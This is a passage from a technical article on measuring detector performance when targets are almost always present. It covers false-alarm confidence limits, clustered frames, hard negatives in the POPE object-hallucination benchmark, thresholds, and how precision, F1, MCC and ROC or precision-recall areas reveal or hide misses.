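If the detector had raised no false alarms instead of 2, its precision would have been 323 / 323, or 1.0. That could happen by luck. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 4% has a probability of 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13%, of raising no false alarms in 50 independent empty frames. With a true rate of 1%, the probability is 61%.

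### The rule of three

To see which false-alarm rates are compatible with a clean result, an evaluator can look for the rate F at which n empty frames would produce no false alarms only 5% of the time:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3, so for n above about 30 the solution is close to 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. With 50 clean frames, the evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 6%.

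Hanley and Lippman-Hand published the rule in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to use it. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

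The rule of three's 3/n limit is one-sided. Bland's *Detecting a single event* tabulates the stricter two-sided limit, which is 7.1% after 50 clean cases. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 350 clean cases by his table and 300 by the rule of three.

Some standard methods fail when a test shows no false alarms. The width of the textbook (Wald) interval is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which is zero when the observed rate p is 0 or 1, so it would put the false-alarm rate at exactly 0%. Bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the test data, has the same problem, because resampling 50 clean frames yields only clean frames. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) found these two methods the least accurate in simulations of precision and recall scores, and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval. For 0 false alarms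 in 50 frames, the Wilson upper limit is also 7.1%.

### A tight limit on precision and a loose one on false alarms

Precision itself seems much better established. All 323 of the detector's reports were right, so by the rule of three at most 3 / 323 of its reports are wrong, and precision is at least 99%. Each score's interval depends on its own denominator. *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data* (Shang, Langlois and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an example of 5,000 emails, where the margin of error for precision was 5.3 points because the classifier had flagged only 160 of them.

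The two limits on the invented walk are consistent. With a false-alarm rate of 6%, the formula from the previous section gives a precision of 99.1% when people are present in 95% of frames, but about 23% when they are present in only 5%.

The next table shows how many empty frames it takes to do better, assuming a recall of 34% and no false alarms in those frames.

| Empty frames, all clean | Total frames needed at 95% prevalence | Upper limit on false-alarm rate | Precision at 5% prevalence, at that limit |
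|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 6% | 23% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 3% | 37% |
| 300 | 6,000 | 1% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.3% | 86% |
| 3,000 | 60,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

Collecting empty frames on purpose takes far less work than walking past people for 60,000 frames. In a test with several kinds of target, an encounter with a chair can also serve as a case without a person. *An Affordable AI-Integrated Smart Cane for Multimodal Mobility Assistance* (Akarma, Ahmad and Syed, 2026) describes a test of a cane on about 600 encounters with five kinds of obstacle. It reports 1.7 false alarms per 100 cases without a person, and 7.5 per 100 cases without a potted plant.

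A clean result also does little to distinguish between two low false-alarm rates. Kaur (2026) calculates this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* for safety tests in which a model gives no harmful answers, and the same mathematics applies to false alarms. Fifty clean frames are 0.78 times as likely at a false-alarm rate of 1% as at 0.5%, which is hardly any evidence either way. By Kaur's figures, it would take 458 clean frames to favour the lower rate by a factor of ten. The difference matters to a wearer in a quiet building, where precision would be 64% at the higher rate and 78% at the lower one.

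### Frames from the same walk

All these limits assume independent frames, but a camera that takes a photo every second records nearly the same picture several times. If the detector reports nothing in one frame of an empty corridor, it will probably report nothing in the next, so the second frame adds little evidence.

The intracluster correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results within a walk are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different walks, and 1 if every frame in a walk gives the same result. With N frames in walks of m frames each, the effective number of independent frames is:

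N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The denominator is the design effect. The smart-glasses study had 3,175 frames from 80 walks, or about 40 per walk. If ρ were 0.2, the design effect would be 1 + 39 × 0.2 = 8.8, and the 3,175 frames would carry about as much information as 360 independent ones.

The 0.2 is only an illustration, and measured values of ρ vary widely. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Across 30 models, ρ averaged about 0.90, and the resulting design effect of about 40 widened a typical margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 points. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a median ρ of 0.001 when it compared pairs of models on a general test grouped into 14 subjects. But each subject had about 859 questions, so even this correlation nearly doubled the number of questions needed. For one pair of models,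 the design effect was 31.5.

When a detector has raised no false alarms, an evaluator can't estimate ρ for false alarms, because every empty frame has the same result. One cautious solution is to count whole clusters. Ding and Zhang (2026) did this in *SpecLook* for a system that answers questions about images. The system gave 681 answers that had passed a built-in check, and all were correct. Treating these answers as independent would give an upper limit of 0.44% on the error rate. But the answers came from only 182 images, so Ding and Zhang used 182 as the sample size and got a limit of 1.63% of images.

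The reconstruction of the smart-glasses data gave about 270 empty frames. If they were independent and the researchers included them in the score, the false-alarm rate would be at most 1.1%. If each of the 80 walks counts as one trial, the upper limit is 3.8% of walks, assuming every walk had at least one empty frame. If each of the ten wearers counts as one trial, because a person's height and head movements affect all their frames, the upper limit is 26% of wearers. The true uncertainty probably lies between these extremes, but I wouldn't rely on the 1.1%. Anglin adds that clustered data require adjusting the degrees of freedom as well as the sample size, which widens the intervals further when there are few people.

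### Posters, mirrors and mannequins

More walks along the same corridor would not show how the glasses behave elsewhere. A hard negative is a case where the target is absent but something easily mistaken for it is present. For a person detector, that could be a poster of a face, a mannequin, a newsreader on a screen or the wearer's reflection in a mirror. The corridor had none of these, though a life-size portrait might well have fooled a face detector.

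The overall false-alarm rate is an average over easy and hard empty frames:

F = (1 − h) × F(easy) + h × F(hard)

Here h is the share of empty frames that contain a lookalike. In a bare corridor h is zero, so F(hard) drops out and can't be measured there, however many frames are tested. Suppose a detector raises a false alarm in 0.1% of empty frames without a poster and 30% of those with one. In a shopping street where a tenth of the empty frames show a poster, its false-alarm rate is 3.1%. With a recall of 34% and a prevalence of 5%, its precision would be 95% at the corridor's false-alarm rate but 37% at the street's.

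Mirrors are harder to score than posters because a mirror may show a real person standing behind the wearer. Reporting that person as "ahead" would be right about presence but wrong about direction.

### A benchmark with misleading absent objects

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test built around cases of this kind. Vision-language models answer written questions about pictures, and they sometimes mention objects that are not there. The benchmark, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), asks questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" about 500 photos from MSCOCO, a collection in which annotators labelled 80 kinds of everyday object. Each photo comes with three questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent, so prevalence is 50%.

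POPE has three versions, which differ only in how they choose the absent objects:

- Random: any objects that are not in the photo.
- Popular: the objects that appear most often in the whole collection but not in this photo.
- Adversarial: objects that usually appear alongside those in the photo, such as skis in a snowboarding scene.

Li and colleagues chose these versions because they had found that models tend to report absent objects that are common or that fit the scene. About half of the wrongly reported objects were among the ten most frequent in the collection.

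Several early models answered "yes" to nearly every question. On the random version, LLaVA had a recall of 99.8% and a precision of 52.3%, little better than the 50% precision it would have had by always answering "yes".

Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, later ran 17 newer models. These are the false alarms of four of them, out of 1,500 questions about absent objects in each version:

| Model | Recall | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
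|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 93.5% | 60 | 229 | 361 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 91.2% | 88 | 176 | 328 |
| Ovis2-8B | 86.0% | 22 | 74 | 132 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 79.7% | 10 | 46 | 64 |

Recall is the same in all three versions because the questions about present objects are the same. InternVL2.5-26B gives six times as many false alarms in the adversarial version as in the random one. At 95% prevalence, this would lower the model's precision only from 99.8% to 98.7%.

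The number of false alarms also depends on how an evaluator reads the model's answers. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026) compares two ways of extracting a yes or no from the same run of LLaVA-1.5-7B. One compares the model's scores for "yes" and "no" in a spelling the model never produces at that point. On the adversarial version, this method raised false alarms from 182 to 842 and lowered F1 by 6.1 points. Five of the six papers surveyed had reported improvements smaller than that, and none described how it had read the answers.

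### When the labels are wrong

Neuhaus and Hein also checked POPE's labels. Two people looked at all 500 photos again and agreed on a new label for every question. Of the "yes" labels, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. RePOPE corrects the wrong labels and drops the ambiguous questions.

Many of the wrong "yes" labels came from lookalikes, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle, or a mouse and keyboard labelled as a laptop. The original labels therefore counted some false alarms as hits, and POPE accidentally contained about 140 hard negatives. With the corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B's false alarms on the random version rose from 60 to 111. At least 51 of them must have come from those 140 or so questions, a false-alarm rate of more than a third, compared with 4% on the original random absent objects.

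The corrections changed the rankings too. By average F1 over the three versions, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth, while InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The larger model had correctly answered "no" for many absent objects, but the old labels listed those objects as present, so its answers were scored as misses. Its recall rose from 83.1% to 93.4%.

Some papers, including *Mask What Matters* (2026), now use the corrected labels. Ding and Zhang report results with both sets. With DeepEyes-7B as its large model, their system's accuracy on the random, popular and adversarial versions was 93.1%, 90.6% and 89.0% with the original labels, and 96.8%, 94.7% and 93.7% with the corrected ones. They also looked at 234 apparent errors that the system's small model had made with high confidence. RePOPE reversed the label for 137 of these and dropped 41 as ambiguous, which left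 56 real errors. Neuhaus and Hein recommend adding DASH-B, a similar benchmark with harder absent objects, because many models already score above 90% on both present and absent objects.

Label errors can hide false alarms, especially when the target is almost always present. If 1% of the 950 "occupied" labels on the invented walk were wrong, nine or ten frames would be empty in addition to the 50 the evaluator knew about. Any false alarm in those frames would count as a hit, so precision could still be 1.0.

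## Why do detectors miss targets that are in front of them?

An imbalance in the data a detector learns from can cause it to miss targets. A test set full of targets does not cause misses, but it keeps precision from reflecting them.

### Imbalance in training

The truck classifier in *Introduction to Computer Vision* trained on far fewer trucks than cats, dogs or automobiles. Its test set had 150 pictures of each. The classifier found 13 of the 150 trucks and labelled 5 other pictures as trucks, which gives a precision of 72% and a recall of 9%. It labelled 103 of the 137 missed trucks as automobiles. When a picture could show either vehicle, "automobile" was the better guess during training because automobiles were over four times as common.

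Trucks made up only a quarter of the test set, so high prevalence did not cause the low recall. If they had made up 95%, precision would be 99.3% by the formula, and recall would still be 9%.

The shortage of trucks may not be the only cause. The classifier also labelled 68 of the 150 cats as dogs, although it had trained on as many cats as dogs. The book sets retraining on equal numbers of trucks and automobiles as an exercise and gives no result.

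*Data Presentation Over Architecture* (2026) has a more extreme example, from predicting which borrowers will default. On one dataset, three of four standard models predicted no defaults at the usual threshold of 0.5, so their recall was zero and their precision was undefined.

Such models may still give higher scores to the rare class. If they do, lowering the threshold recovers some of the misses. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026) describes this remedy as well supported. Among other work, it cites a test of automatic threshold selection on 138 drug-discovery datasets, in which most classifiers improved.

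Training imbalance makes a detector miss its target only when the target is rare in the training data. A detector trained on frames like those from the smart-glasses corridor, where about nine in ten showed a person, would tend to report people too often. GlAccess used a face detector trained on a separate public collection, so the balance of the corridor frames did not affect it.

### A threshold that is too high

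How many misses a lower threshold would recover depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose that the scores of empty frames follow a normal distribution, and that the scores of occupied frames follow another with the same spread but a higher average. The running detector's two rates then fix the distance between the averages:

- A false-alarm rate of 4% puts the threshold 1.75 standard deviations above the average empty frame.
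- A recall of 34% puts it 0.41 standard deviations above the average occupied frame.
- The two averages are therefore 1.34 standard deviations apart.

For a false-alarm rate of 20%, the threshold has to drop to 0.84 standard deviations above the average empty frame. That is 0.50 below the average occupied frame, and 69% of a normal distribution lies above that point. The same steps give the other rows of this table:

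| False-alarm rate | Recall | Misses in 950 occupied frames | Precision at 95% prevalence | Precision at 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 797 | 99.7% | 94.2% |
| 4% | 34% | 627 | 99.4% | 89.5% |
| 20% | 69% | 294 | 98.5% | 77.5% |
| 50% | 91% | 86 | 97.2% | 64.5% |

On the invented walk, the detector in the third row finds 333 more occupied frames than in the second and raises 8 more false alarms. Precision falls by less than one point on the walk, but the same change lowers it by 12 points on a balanced set.

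Precision on the walk therefore cannot guide the choice of threshold. An engineer who maximized precision would pick the threshold in the first row, or a stricter one, and miss more than four people in five. An engineer who only required 95% precision would accept every row, and also an always-yes baseline.

The normal distributions may be too optimistic. Suppose instead that the detector always catches 31% of the occupied frames and scores the rest like empty ones, perhaps because the faces in them are tiny. Its recall is again 34% at a false-alarm rate of 4%, but rises only to 45% at a rate of 20%. At that higher rate and 95% prevalence, its precision would be 97.7% instead of 98.5%, so a 24-point difference in recall between the two models changes precision by less than one point.

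*CAppleNet* (2026) measured the trade-off on a detector that finds the two ends of an apple. Raising the threshold from 0.15 to 0.60 increased precision from 88.9% to 96.3% and cut recall from 92.1% to 79.9%. At 0.70, recall fell to 68.8%. The software's default threshold of 0.25 gave a lower F1 than 0.15.

*ROD-Dataset* (2026), a benchmark of street obstacles for visually impaired pedestrians, compares six detectors at a threshold of 0.25 and reports their recall for each type of obstacle. People and cars make up 36.2% of the objects in its test, so a detector could have high overall recall and still miss every fire hydrant.

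### Waiting for more evidence

A designer can also make a detector conservative by requiring several detections in a row. Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Mind, Not the Move*, tried this together with higher thresholds in SENSEI, an assistance system whose targets are a user's misunderstandings. SENSEI compares the user's steps in a task with an expert's and flags apparent gaps in the user's knowledge. By default, it flags a gap as soon as the gap's estimated probability exceeds 0.5. With this default, recall was 73–83% and precision 46–66% in three simulated tasks.

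The researchers varied the threshold from 0.1 to 0.95 and the number of consecutive detections from one to five. They report that getting precision above 80% brought recall down to about 60%, but the cost differed between tasks. These are the default settings and the ones with the best F1:

| Task | Default precision | Default recall | Precision at best F1 | Recall at best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
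| Making breakfast | 66% | 76% | 90% | 62% |
| Cooking game | 65% | 83% | 81% | 76% |
| Planetary rover | 46% | 73% | 89% | 59% |

Precision could change this much because misunderstandings were rare. A baseline that flagged nearly every piece of knowledge had a precision of only 4–10%, roughly the prevalence of misunderstandings.

If frames were independent, requiring two consecutive detections on the invented walk would cut recall from 34% to about 12% and the false-alarm rate from 4% to 0.16%. Real consecutive frames resemble each other, so both rates would probably fall less.

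### Small, distant and hidden targets

Distance caused most of the misses in the smart-glasses study. A face twice as far away is half as wide in the picture and covers a quarter of the pixels. With a 64-degree lens like the one on those glasses, a face 15 cm wide is about 15 pixels wide at 5 metres and about 4 pixels wide at 20 metres, in a picture 640 pixels wide. At 4 pixels, a face is hard to tell from a door handle, so lowering the threshold enough to detect such a small face may also cause many false alarms.

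Newer systems also do worse at long range. *Foundation4D* (2026), a perception system for self-driving vehicles, had a mean average precision of 52% within 64 metres and 11% between 108 and 200 metres. Mean average precision reflects false alarms and poorly placed boxes as well as misses, so recall may have fallen less steeply.

*A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026) plots recall against the area a target covers in the picture, then uses the curve to simulate cameras at street crossings. Adding a second camera across the road raised recall by 10–13 percentage points, presumably because people far from one camera are closer to the other. The simulation assumes that the two cameras miss people independently, which would be too optimistic in fog.

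A detector can also miss a nearby person who is partly hidden. In *Occlusion for Free* (2026), a detector missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians in street images and 27% of largely hidden ones. The hidden pedestrians were also farther away on average (16.9 metres compared with 13.2), so distance may explain some of the difference.

### A face standing in for a person

Some detectors look for a proxy that is narrower than the real target. GlAccess looked for faces, so its recall for people could be no higher than this:

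recall for people = share of occupied frames with a visible face × recall for visible faces

Everyone in the corridor test walked towards the wearer, which made the first factor look better than it would be in many other places. Someone standing ahead in a queue faces away from the wearer, so even a perfect face detector with the lowest possible threshold would miss them. Scoring only the frames with a visible head would still include this case, because the back of the person's head is visible.

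Head detection is a weaker proxy for a person's presence when the passerby is close to the wearer, even if the two face each other. Within 6 feet, the camera sometimes captured part of the passerby without the head, so even a perfect head detector would have had a recall of only about 85%. Lee and colleagues suggest also detecting other body parts and adding a proximity sensor.

The smart office detector described earlier also used a proxy. It inferred occupancy from the air, so it could miss someone who had just walked in and had hardly changed the air yet.

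### Blur, framing and rotation

Blind people cannot check a picture by eye before sending it to a model. Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, measured how much picture quality matters when a model identifies a household product. They had four vision-language models describe 1,859 photos from VizWiz, a collection of pictures taken by blind people. Researchers then checked by hand whether each description matched the product, brand and variety.

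| Photos | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quality problem | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Any quality problem | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Poor framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |

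Of the photos with a quality problem, 59% had more than one. GPT-4.1 identified 69.4% of the products in photos with multiple problems.

Garg and colleagues left the worst photos out of the test, keeping only those that at least three of five crowdworkers could describe and in which the researchers could verify the product. Accuracy would probably be lower across all the photos blind people take, though newer models may handle blur better.

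These figures don't measure recall for presence, because a model that mistakes fried chicken for grilled chicken is marked wrong even though it detected the food. Every photo also contained a product, so the test could not measure how often the models would name a product when there was none.

### Unfamiliar scenes

A threshold chosen on familiar pictures can be too high for unfamiliar ones, because the detector may give real targets in them lower scores. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment by Oksuz and colleagues, who trained a detector on one collection of street images, tuned its thresholds on similar images and tested it on another collection, where its errors were mostly misses.

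Open-vocabulary detectors take the names of the objects to look for as text, including names that were not categories in their training. Changing the wording can change an object's score even when the picture stays the same. According to *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026), the same object may score 0.78 under one wording and 0.15 under another. A threshold of 0.35 would keep the first detection and discard the second.

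Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, tested five open-vocabulary detectors on 3,592 aerial and satellite images with 86,558 labelled objects in 80 categories. The detectors had learned mainly from ground-level photos, in which a car's wheels are visible, and he did not retrain them. OWLv2 did best, with a recall of 24.7% and a precision of 31.3%.

He calls three of the others, Grounding DINO, YOLO-World and YOLOE, "conservative", and gives their precision as 36–93% and their recall as 0.3–3.9%. But the run with 0.3% recall had only 11% precision. The other runs of these three models had 37–93% precision and 1.5–3.9% recall.

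Grounding DINO's results depended heavily on the names it received:

| Names given to Grounding DINO | Precision | Recall | Objects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 categories at once | 11.1% | 0.3% | 218 |
| Only categories in the image, together | 69.7% | 3.1% | 2,650 |
| Only categories in the image, one at a time | 60.4% | 3.9% | 3,409 |
| With "Aerial view of" added to each name | 92.6% | 2.3% | 2,014 |

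Tsourveloudis concludes from the improvement after the first row that confusion between categories is the main bottleneck. That fits the rise in F1 from 0.5% to 7.4%, but confusion explains few of the misses, because the detector missed 96% of the objects in the picture even when it received only their names. The unfamiliar viewpoint and the small size of many objects (often under 20 pixels in one of the four source datasets) seem more likely to have caused the rest.

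The second and third rows also have the same problem as the corridor. The detector never received the name of an absent category, so it could not report one. Some of the increase in precision from 11% to 60–70% probably comes from ruling out those false positives.

It isn't clear how many objects a lower threshold would have recovered. Tsourveloudis set a final threshold of 0.1 to capture the full range of recall, but an earlier filter had already removed boxes with confidence below 0.35. The images also held an average of 24 labelled objects each, and the test counted every object separately. A detector that found one of twenty ships in a harbour would have 19 misses in this test, while a presence detector would only have to report that there was a ship.

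## Which summary scores reveal the misses, and which hide them?

Researchers often reduce the four outcomes of a test to a single score. A score for choosing between presence detectors should fall when a detector misses more people, and it should rank a working detector above one that ignores the camera. Few common scores do both when the target is almost always present.

The table below scores three detectors on the invented walk: the running detector, the always-yes baseline, and the nearly silent detector from an earlier section, which has a recall of 3.4% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%.

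| Score | Definition | Running detector | Nearly silent detector | Always-yes baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | hits / all reports | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy | (hits + correct silences) / all frames | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.95 |
| F1 | 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses) | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Informedness | recall − false-alarm rate | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0 |
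| Matthews correlation | correlation between labels and reports | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0 (by convention) |
| Precision at 50% prevalence | recall / (recall + false-alarm rate) | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.50 |

Accuracy and F1 are much lower for the nearly silent detector, so they reveal misses, but both are highest for the baseline. Precision at 50% prevalence ranks the baseline last but is the same for the other two detectors. Only balanced accuracy, informedness and the Matthews correlation rank all three sensibly.

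### Why accuracy and F1 prefer the baseline

Replacing the running detector with the baseline would turn 627 misses into hits and 48 correct silences into false alarms, for a net gain of 579 correct frames. A detector beats the baseline on accuracy only if it has more correct silences than misses. The walk has 50 empty frames, so a detector can miss at most 49 of the 950 occupied ones and still beat the baseline.

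Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024), in *Mind your prevalence!*, write accuracy as a weighted average:

accuracy = π × recall + (1 − π) × specificity

At 95% prevalence, accuracy gives recall 19 times the weight of specificity. The example detector's accuracy of 0.37 is therefore close to its recall of 0.34, and the baseline loses little accuracy by having a specificity of zero.

F1 ignores the empty frames on which a detector correctly stays silent. Flach and Kull (2015) point out in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves* that any detector with precision or recall below the prevalence has a lower F1 than the always-yes baseline. A detector that finds 94% of the occupied frames and never raises a false alarm would be excellent for a wearer, but its F1 on the walk is 0.969, below the baseline's 0.974.

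A balanced test does not always solve this. At 50% prevalence, the running detector's F1 is 0.49, lower than the baseline's 0.67, because its recall of 34% is still below the prevalence.

Treating the empty corridor as the target reverses the ranking. The running detector then has a precision of 0.07, a recall of 0.96 and an F1 of 0.13. The baseline never reports an empty corridor, so its F1 is 0. Accuracy, balanced accuracy, informedness and the Matthews correlation are the same whichever class is the target.

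### Balanced accuracy and informedness

Balanced accuracy gives recall and specificity equal weight. Guesné and colleagues show that it equals the accuracy a detector would have at 50% prevalence. Informedness, also known as Youden's index, is the same score on a scale from −1 to 1:

informedness = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

Guessing gives an informedness of 0 at any prevalence, apart from luck.

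Giving equal weight to cases with and without the target doesn't suit every setting. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which describes a competition to detect early signs of cancer in the oesophagus, warns that balanced accuracy can overstate a detector's usefulness when targets are rare, because it does not reflect the number of false alarms. The detector in the running example still has a balanced accuracy of 0.65 at 5% prevalence, where most of its reports are wrong.

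Both scores also depend on correct labels. In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody (2023) simulated a classifier with 80% recall and 80% specificity and scored it against labels with error rates of 2%, 10% or 18%. With imperfect labels, even recall, specificity and informedness varied with prevalence.

When there are few empty frames, a few wrong labels can change the scores a lot. Suppose an annotator on the invented walk overlooks a distant person in 10 frames where the detector correctly reported someone, and labels those frames empty. The detector then appears to have 12 false alarms in 60 empty frames. Its false-alarm rate rises from 4% to 20%, and its informedness drops from 0.30 to 0.13.

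### The Matthews correlation coefficient

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, here whether a person is present and whether the detector reports one. It runs from −1 to 1:

MCC = (hits × correct silences − false alarms × misses) / √(reports × silent frames × occupied frames × empty frames)

For the running detector, the Matthews correlation coefficient is 14,250 / √(325 × 675 × 950 × 50), or 0.14. The baseline reports the target in every frame, so the formula gives 0/0. Chicco and Jurman replace the zero counts with a small number and let it approach zero, which gives a limit of 0.

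One reason to prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) to accuracy and F1 is that it is high only when a classifier does well on both classes. In one published example, a classifier correctly identifies 90 of 91 sick patients but calls all 9 healthy people sick. The reported scores are 0.90 for accuracy, 0.95 for F1 and −0.03 for MCC, and recalculating from the counts confirms all three.

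In the paper's text, however, the classifier recognises one healthy person, while in its table it recognises none. If the text were right, accuracy would be 0.91 and F1 would still be 0.95, but MCC would be +0.20, because a single case can change MCC a lot when one class is so small.

The classifier in this example answers "yes" almost every time, whereas the corridor detector does so too rarely. In another of Chicco and Jurman's examples, a classifier finds only 5 of 75 sick patients. Its accuracy is 0.24, its F1 is 0.12 and its MCC is −0.24, so the misses show in all three scores. The main advantage of MCC when the target is common is that a detector can't get a high score by always answering "yes".

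*ESR Essentials*, recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, also favours MCC for imbalanced data. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (Chicco and Jurman, 2023) proposes it as the standard score for binary classification.

Critics object that MCC depends on prevalence. If the detector in the running example keeps the same recall and false-alarm rate, its MCC is 0.29 at 5% prevalence, 0.38 at 50%, 0.14 at 95% and 0.06 at 99%. Guesné and colleagues give an example in which this dependence makes an improvement look like a decline. Restricting a model to the cases it was suited for raised its sensitivity from 68% to 71% and its specificity from 85% to 89%. But prevalence in the test also rose, from 60% to 90%, and MCC fell from 0.52 to 0.38.

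They propose a balanced MCC, which is the value at 50% prevalence:

balanced MCC = informedness / √(1 − (recall − specificity)²)

In their example it rises from 0.54 to 0.61, as it should.

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) criticizes the way MCC scales errors. MCC equals informedness multiplied by a factor that grows as a detector's answers become more one-sided. A detector with a recall of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 69% has the same informedness as the running detector, 0.30, but its MCC on the walk is 0.42, compared with the running detector's 0.14. The paper recommends expected cost over MCC. Expected cost weights each kind of error by how much harm it does, then adds up the errors.

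*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) constructs a case in which adding errors raises MCC from 0 to 0.07. Foody shows that even coin tosses can have a high MCC if the labels contain the same mistakes. For example, classifying 1,000 balanced cases by coin toss produces about 500 mistakes. If the labels contain 300 of those mistakes, divided evenly between the classes, 800 answers look correct and MCC is 0.6.

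The low MCC of 0.14 fairly describes the detector in the corridor, where a wearer can infer almost nothing from silence. Informedness or the balanced MCC is safer than MCC for comparing detectors tested at different prevalences.

### Correcting precision for prevalence

Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, define calibrated precision, which adjusts precision to a chosen reference prevalence π₀. It gives the same result as the adjustment by Brabec and Machlica described earlier, but reweights only the false alarms:

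calibrated precision = hits / (hits + k × false alarms), where k = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

For the invented walk, with a reference prevalence of 50%, k is 19, so the 2 false alarms count as 38 and calibrated precision is 0.895, as in the table above. Siblini and colleagues compared the formula with the average of 1,000 random subsamples at the reference prevalence, using card payments with 0.17% fraud, and got very similar results. They advise choosing a reference that suits the task rather than defaulting to 50%.

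Flach and Kull rescale precision and recall so that the prevalence becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

precision gain = (precision − π) / ((1 − π) × precision)

recall gain = (recall − π) / ((1 − π) × recall)

The running detector has a precision gain of 0.88. Williams shows that precision gain simplifies to 1 − F/R, so it doesn't depend on prevalence. But the nearly silent detector has the same F/R, so its precision gain is also 0.88. Correcting precision for prevalence removes the baseline's unfair advantage but doesn't reveal the misses.

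Recall gain reveals the misses, but on an awkward scale. It is −0.61 / 0.017, or about −36, for the running detector and 1 for the baseline. Any recall below 95% gives a negative gain, which means the detector has a lower F1 than the baseline. Flach and Kull plot only gains between 0 and 1, so the running detector would not appear on their graph.

The gains are easier to use when the target is the scarcer class, as Siblini and colleagues assume throughout. With the empty corridor as the target, the example detector has a recall gain of almost 1 but a precision gain of only 0.31, because the misses now count as false reports of an empty corridor. The toolbox *meval* (2025) has a new implementation for plotting these curves, as the original code had not been maintained for years.

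### Areas under curves

The scores so far describe a detector at one threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a random occupied frame gets a higher score than a random empty one, so guessing gives 0.5 at any prevalence.

A guesser's precision equals the prevalence at every threshold, so on the invented walk a precision-recall area of 0.95 means no skill.

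McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, derive formulas that make the two areas easy to compare:

ROC area = 1 − average of F

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (F / share of frames reported)

The area under the ROC curve and the area under the precision-recall curve can both be calculated by setting the threshold at the score of each occupied frame in turn, averaging a penalty for false alarms, and subtracting the result from 1. The precision-recall formula also multiplies the penalty by the share of frames that are empty. At 95% prevalence that share is 0.05, which keeps the area close to 1.

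The previous section gave two models of how the running detector might score its frames. In one, a lower threshold would recover many misses. In the other, most of the missed frames score like empty ones, so it would recover few. These are the areas for each:

| Area | Recoverable misses | Misses that look like empty frames | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Precision-recall, person as target | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
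| Precision-recall, empty corridor as target | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

When the target is a person, the area under the precision-recall curve hardly distinguishes the two detectors. The area under the ROC curve does distinguish them, and so does the area under the precision-recall curve with the empty corridor as the target.

Many researchers nevertheless prefer the precision-recall area for imbalanced data. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives the usual reason. The false-alarm rate divides by the number of negative cases, so when there are a great many of them, the rate can look small despite many false alarms. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, uses average precision as its main score because it is sensitive to errors among the highest-scoring cases, which matter most in screening. It also reports the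 ROC area.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, disagree. They simulated three classifiers on sets of 10,000 cases, with one positive case for every 1, 9 or 99 negative ones. Each classifier's typical ROC area stayed the same, while its precision-recall area changed drastically. In the earlier example from *Model validation in machine learning*, where average precision fell by half, the ROC area was 0.934 at both 50% and 5% prevalence. Richardson and colleagues also tried two corrections to the precision-recall area, subtracting the prevalence and dividing by the prevalence, but neither removed the effect of prevalence.

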